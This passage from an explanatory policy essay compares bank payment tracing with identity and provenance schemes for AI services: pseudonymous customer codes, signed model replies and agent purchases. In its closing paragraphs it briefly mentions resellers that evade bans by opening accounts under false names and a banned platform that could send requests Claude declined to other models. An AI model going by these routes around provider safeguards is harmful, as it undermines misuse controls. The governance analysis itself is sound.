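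Another objection is surveillance. A developer with a verified name for every user would hold a searchable record of what millions of people had asked, and governments would want access to it. The June order shows how quickly a government can make a fact about users, in that case their nationality, a condition of service.

Pseudonymous codes, which work like the reference numbers in domestic wires, address much of this. The developer could block Leila's code within seconds if it saw an attack in progress, and ask the app for her name later if the case was serious enough. Until then, it could usually judge a request by its content and the code's history. For the few services that depend on a particular fact, such as membership of an approved laboratory, the app could confirm only that fact.

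The arrangement needs rules about who may ask for the name and on what grounds. If any developer could demand it for any suspected breach of its terms, the code would not protect anyone's identity. Requiring a court order, or limiting requests to a short list of serious harms and recording each request, would be more defensible.

If the app gave each developer a different code for Leila, the developers could not combine their records to build a profile of her. They also could not compare records to spot one person spreading a harmful project across several models, as the US agencies want. Developers can still share other clues about accounts already under investigation, and Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing these clues is slower than matching names but affects far fewer people.

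When an app looks up a company's keys to check a signed reply, whoever handles the lookup learns which AI services a person uses and roughly when. Flores recommends that apps download the entire register and keep the results of lookups, so that each conversation does not create a new trace.

### How far providers resemble banks

The table applies the report's five questions to customers, replies and agents.

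| Question | Customers | Replies | Agents' purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attaches the record? | The app or reseller, if it chooses to | The company that runs the model | The agent's operator, the shop and the buyer |
| In what format? | A code in each developer's own field | Draft designs for signed replies | Signed web requests and mandates |
| How does the next party decide whom to trust? | Account checks and contracts | A proposed register of keys | Published keys and payment companies' checks |
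| What must intermediaries preserve? | Nothing under a general rule | The exact reply and its seal, if anyone is to check them | The signed basket and approval |
| What if the record is missing? | The developer may refuse service | A failed check, if the company promised to sign everything | The shop or payment company decides |

API calls are the AI case most like payments. Developers have accounts, contracts and logs, and they can refuse a request before answering it, whereas a crypto exchange may be unable to refuse incoming coins. A developer could require each authorised router to verify its customers, send a stable code for each one and answer questions within a fixed time. It could check a sample of the codes, as intermediary banks do with payment messages, and end its contract with any router that repeatedly makes up codes.

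This would work on companies that want to stay in business, but it would do much less about the resellers in Anthropic's reports, which pose as thousands of ordinary customers and would never send an honest code. Resellers of AI access routinely open new accounts under false names the same week they lose old ones, which a bank that loses its correspondent in New York cannot do. The duty might still help indirectly, because an account that sent requests for many people without declaring itself a reseller would be breaking a clear rule, and the developer could close it without proving what each request was for.

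Banks also have supervisors who can inspect their customer records and punish them for poor checks. A developer can only threaten to stop doing business with a reseller, and it earns money from every request the reseller sends. Without an outside supervisor, the developer has some reason not to check the reseller too closely.

None of this applies to a model that someone runs on their own computer, because there is no account to check and no company to refuse the request. The research platform that Anthropic banned could more simply send the requests that Claude declined to other companies' models. Identity checks are therefore most useful when the hosted model can do something that the alternatives cannot. The models in the June order may not have met that condition. When Anthropic tested the software flaws behind the government's concern, it found that several less capable models, including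 one of Moonshot's, could also identify them.
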